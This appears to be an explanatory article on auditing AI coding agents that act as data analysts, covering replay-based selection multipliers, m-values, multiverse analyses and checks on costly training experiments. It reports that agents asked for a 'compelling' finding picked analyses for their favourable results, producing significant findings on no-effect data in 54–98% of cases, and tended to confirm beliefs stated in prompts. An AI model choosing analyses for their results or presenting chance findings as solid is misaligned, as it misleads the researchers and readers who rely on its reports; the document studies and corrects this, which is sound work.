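Nobody can restore a human researcher to the state they were in before they saw the data. A coding agent can start again from the same prompt as often as a checker likes, and Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure selection. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The agent receives a prompt and a dataset, chooses an analysis, writes code for it and reports a p-value.
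2. The checker draws random subsamples of the data and runs the agent's saved code on each. This is cheap, because the agent itself plays no part in it.
3. The checker sorts the subsamples into favourable ones, where the code gives a p-value at least as low as the original, and unfavourable ones.
4. Fresh copies of the agent each receive the original prompt and one subsample, and choose an analysis from scratch.
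5. The checker counts how often these copies choose the original analysis in each group.

If the agent would have chosen this analysis whatever the result, the two groups should have similar counts. If it chose the analysis for its result, the count should be higher in the favourable group.

The subsamples have to look like genuine datasets. Resampling usually draws observations with replacement, which produces duplicates that an agent might notice and react to, so Gunsilius and colleagues draw without replacement. They also change the sample size given in the documentation to match the subsample, because agents in early trials noticed the discrepancy and used part of their analysis to try to explain it.

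### Why the correction multiplies the p-value

An ordinary p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if there is no effect, calculated over every dataset that could arise. But readers see the analysis only when the agent chooses it, so they need the same probability calculated over only the datasets where the agent would choose that analysis.

Write Q = q for the event that the agent chooses analysis q, and let u be the p-value it reported. By Bayes' rule,

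P(p ≤ u | Q = q) = P(p ≤ u) · P(Q = q | p ≤ u) / P(Q = q).

If there is no effect and the test is valid, P(p ≤ u) is simply u. The remaining fraction is the selection multiplier,

λ = P(Q = q | p ≤ u) / P(Q = q),

which is how much likelier the agent is to choose the analysis when its result looks favourable than to choose it at all. The corrected p-value is therefore λ times the original.

Counting datasets gives the same answer. If an agent analyses 10,000 datasets with no effect and chooses a certain analysis in 10% of them, readers see that analysis for 1,000 datasets. The analysis would give a p-value of 0.03 or less in 300 of the 10,000. If the agent is twice as likely as usual to choose it in those 300 (λ = 2), it does so in 20% of them, or 60. So 60 of the 1,000 results readers see have a p-value of 0.03 or less. The p-value of 0.03 therefore becomes 0.06, which is no longer significant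 at the usual level.

To estimate λ, let a₁ be the share of replays that choose the original analysis in the favourable group and a₀ the share in the unfavourable group. The overall probability of choosing it is u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀, so

λ = a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀).

In the immigration example, the original p-value was 0.0123. The replays chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, so a₁ = 0.158 and a₀ = 0.064. The formula gives λ ≈ 2.42 and a corrected p-value of about 0.030, which matches the published result. The finding remained significant because even the upper limit for the corrected value was below 0.05.

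### Results on data with no effects

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an imaginary employment programme that had no effect on anything. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and left the choice of outcome, participants and model open. Without selection, about 5% of the findings should have been significant:

| Agent | Significant findings |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
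| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

They then applied the correction to GPT-6-Luna's analyses, using 640 replays for each. The share of significant findings fell from 98% to 5.1%, or five of 99. In 19 of the 99 cases, the model never selected the original analysis again in the replays, so the method had nothing to estimate and counted the finding as not significant. Of the other 80 findings, 6.3% were significant. With the typical multiplier of 19, a reported p-value of 0.03 would have become 0.57.

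The correction also worked on data from three published studies after the researchers had shuffled the treatment or invented one, cutting significant findings from 97.1% to 5.9%. In a simpler simulation, the researchers replaced the agent with a program whose rule was known, so they could calculate the exact correction. With 100 replays in each group, the estimated and exact corrections led to the same verdict in 98% of cases.

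The replay method misses some real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test fixed in advance detected this in 78.8% of datasets, while the replay method found a significant effect in 49.5%. With a rise of 9.6 points, the figures were 99.0% and 87.9%. Letting an agent search and correcting afterwards is therefore a poor substitute for preregistration when researchers already know what they want to test.

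Agents sometimes correct their own p-values for the number of tests they ran, but these corrections are erratic. In an analysis of minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised a p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. The replay method raised it only to 0.053, because the agent often chose the same analysis even when its result was unfavourable. On subsamples of the same data, the agent counted from 6 to 194 tests, so the size of its correction depended largely on chance differences in its search.

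Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of almost exactly 1 on the minimum-wage data and refused to lead with the most striking of about 30 results. But it reported false findings 74% of the time on the simulated trials, so a low multiplier on one task doesn't show that an agent will be reliable on another.

### What replay assumes

The original test has to be valid when nobody selects among analyses, and the data must consist of independent units. The agent also has to describe its analysis accurately, because the checker uses these descriptions to decide whether two analyses match. It must also choose the original analysis often enough for the checker to count repeats, which is difficult to achieve with prompts as open as "find me something interesting".

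The method also assumes that selection works in much the same way on a subsample as on the full dataset. In the simulated trials, each subsample had 200 of the 2,000 participants. A pattern that the agent notices in the full data may disappear in a tenth of it. The replays would then underestimate how much the agent's choice depends on the results, and more replays would not fix this.

The method also covers only the agent's choices. Gunsilius and colleagues assume that the researcher wrote the prompt without looking at the data. Suppose a researcher instead writes 20 prompts, each prescribing one exact analysis, and publishes the analysis with the lowest p-value. Replaying the winning prompt always produces the same analysis, so λ is 1 and the p-value doesn't change. If the 20 tests are independent and there is no effect, the researcher still had a 64% chance of getting at least one result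 significant at the 5% level. A replay can't reveal this search because it reruns only the agent, but a complete log of the researcher's prompts would.

### Comparing a result with the analyses nobody reported

Miao and colleagues use reruns to ask a different question. They keep the data fixed and have many agents analyse it in different ways, which produces a distribution of results that somebody could have reported. The m-value measures how extreme the published result is in that distribution. If T is the result of a randomly drawn analysis and t₀ is the published one,

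m = 2 · min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}.

| Measure | What stays fixed | What varies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p-value | The analysis | The data |
| Selection multiplier | The agent and its prompt | The data, and the agent's choice with it |
| m-value | The data | The analysis |

For the question about immigration and welfare, they collected 4,392 analyses that had passed a review, for about $100. The middle 95% had z-scores between −5.3 and 2.9, so the same data supported significant results in both directions. They then compared 897 analyses by 42 teams of human researchers with this distribution. If the human analyses had been typical draws from it, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did.

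Miao and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with substantial selective reporting. It could also arise because people and agents use different methods. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried, and the results of such analyses could fall at the extremes without any selective reporting. A team may even get a small m-value because it was the only one to find the right method.

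An m-value also depends on who supplies the comparison. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with extreme views would spread the distribution and make extreme claims look ordinary. They repeated the experiment with the model that Miao and colleagues had used, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and again found that agents tended to confirm the beliefs in their prompts. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, the effect vanished. Newer agents may therefore produce a narrower distribution, in which the same published result gets a smaller m-value. (While checking their numbers, they also noticed that the original paper's text gives the gap between the two groups as 5.7 in z-scores, while its supplementary figure shows 4.2.)

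The m-value and the multiplier can lead to different conclusions about the same result. GPT-6-Luna's finding on immigration had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, because many other analyses also gave clearly negative results. But its multiplier of 2.42 showed that the agent had favoured this analysis for its result. The multiplier is better for detecting this kind of selection, while the m-value is more useful for judging whether a conclusion would hold under a different method.

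### Fragile results and intent

In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), Gao and Xiao examined ten published studies from a management journal in a similar way. One agent listed the choices that each study's researchers could have made differently. A second agent removed the invalid alternatives before anyone had seen a result, a third ran all the remaining combinations, and a fourth checked the work. Depending on the main conclusion being tested, 0% to 78% of the valid analyses found a significant result in the published direction. In five of the ten papers, the paper's own data did not support a stated claim that the result was robust.

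The evidence doesn't show that the researchers hid failed tests. They may never have run the analyses that fail, or they may have had good reasons to prefer their own. Some of the agents' methods are also newer than the practices they were testing. An agent judged what counted as valid, which in three papers meant rejecting the published headline analysis. A large selection multiplier doesn't prove intent to deceive either, since a choice can depend on the results without it.

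A checker can use the method to decide what to ask about. In a pilot, Gao and Xiao had 150 agents estimate trends in financial-market data. The agents' estimates for trading volume varied widely, with the middle half spanning 10.7 percentage points a year. The choice between measuring volume in dollars and in shares explained 95% of the variation. If a paper on trading volume gives only one of these figures, asking for the other is probably more useful than asking generally for robustness checks.

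### When each data point is a training run

Gunsilius and colleagues could run their agents on hundreds of subsamples because the data already existed. In a dose-response study of training data, each point on the curve requires an expensive training run. If each of 640 replays repeated the fifteen-run experiment, the checker would need to train 9,600 models.

Subsampling the finished runs does not solve the problem. Answers from the same run are not independent, so the checker would have to keep them together, as Gunsilius and colleagues did with respondents from the same country. Taking one run per dose gives 243 possible subsamples, but each has only five runs, and the theory behind the correction relies on large samples. With five runs, a test based on order can also give only two significant p-values.

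Shuffling works better for small experiments. Suppose an agent has analysed the fifteen finished runs and reported a significant trend. The checker randomly reassigns the doses among the runs, which breaks any real link between dose and behaviour, and has a fresh copy of the agent analyse the shuffled data. After 199 shuffles, the checker counts how often the agent reported a p-value at least as low as the original. If it did so 11 times, the p-value for the whole procedure, including the agent's search, is (11 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 6%. Shuffling requires no new training, and there are about 168 million ways to assign fifteen runs to five doses. It can't detect that the researchers removed a dose before giving the data to the agent, because the shuffled data lack that dose too.

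The multiverse approach also applies to every step after training. If researchers publish all their models' answers, a checker can change the judge's threshold, put incoherent answers back in or use a different trend test, then see whether the curve still rises. In steering experiments, testing a new dose only requires running the model again, so a checker can also repeat the whole search, including the choice of layer and strength.

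Finding missing runs still depends on records, and expensive runs are harder to hide than quick analyses because they leave bills, scheduler entries and saved models. Suppose a paper reports fifteen runs, each taking 40 hours on one processor, for a total of 600 hours. If the project used 1,000 hours, the other 400 would be enough for ten unreported runs, though pilots and crashes could also account for that time.

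When the records are missing too, a checker can train models at the dose that seems to have been left out. If the paper on the invented experiment had skipped 25%, the checker could train three models at that dose, and three at 50% to confirm that the set-up reproduces the published result, for less than half the cost of the original study. Based on the published curve, the rate at 25% should fall between the 0.3% found at the 10% dose and the 11.2% found at the 50% dose. If the new models at 25% gave harmful answers 20% of the time, the paper's claim of a steady rise would be wrong, whether or not the researchers had trained a model at that dose.
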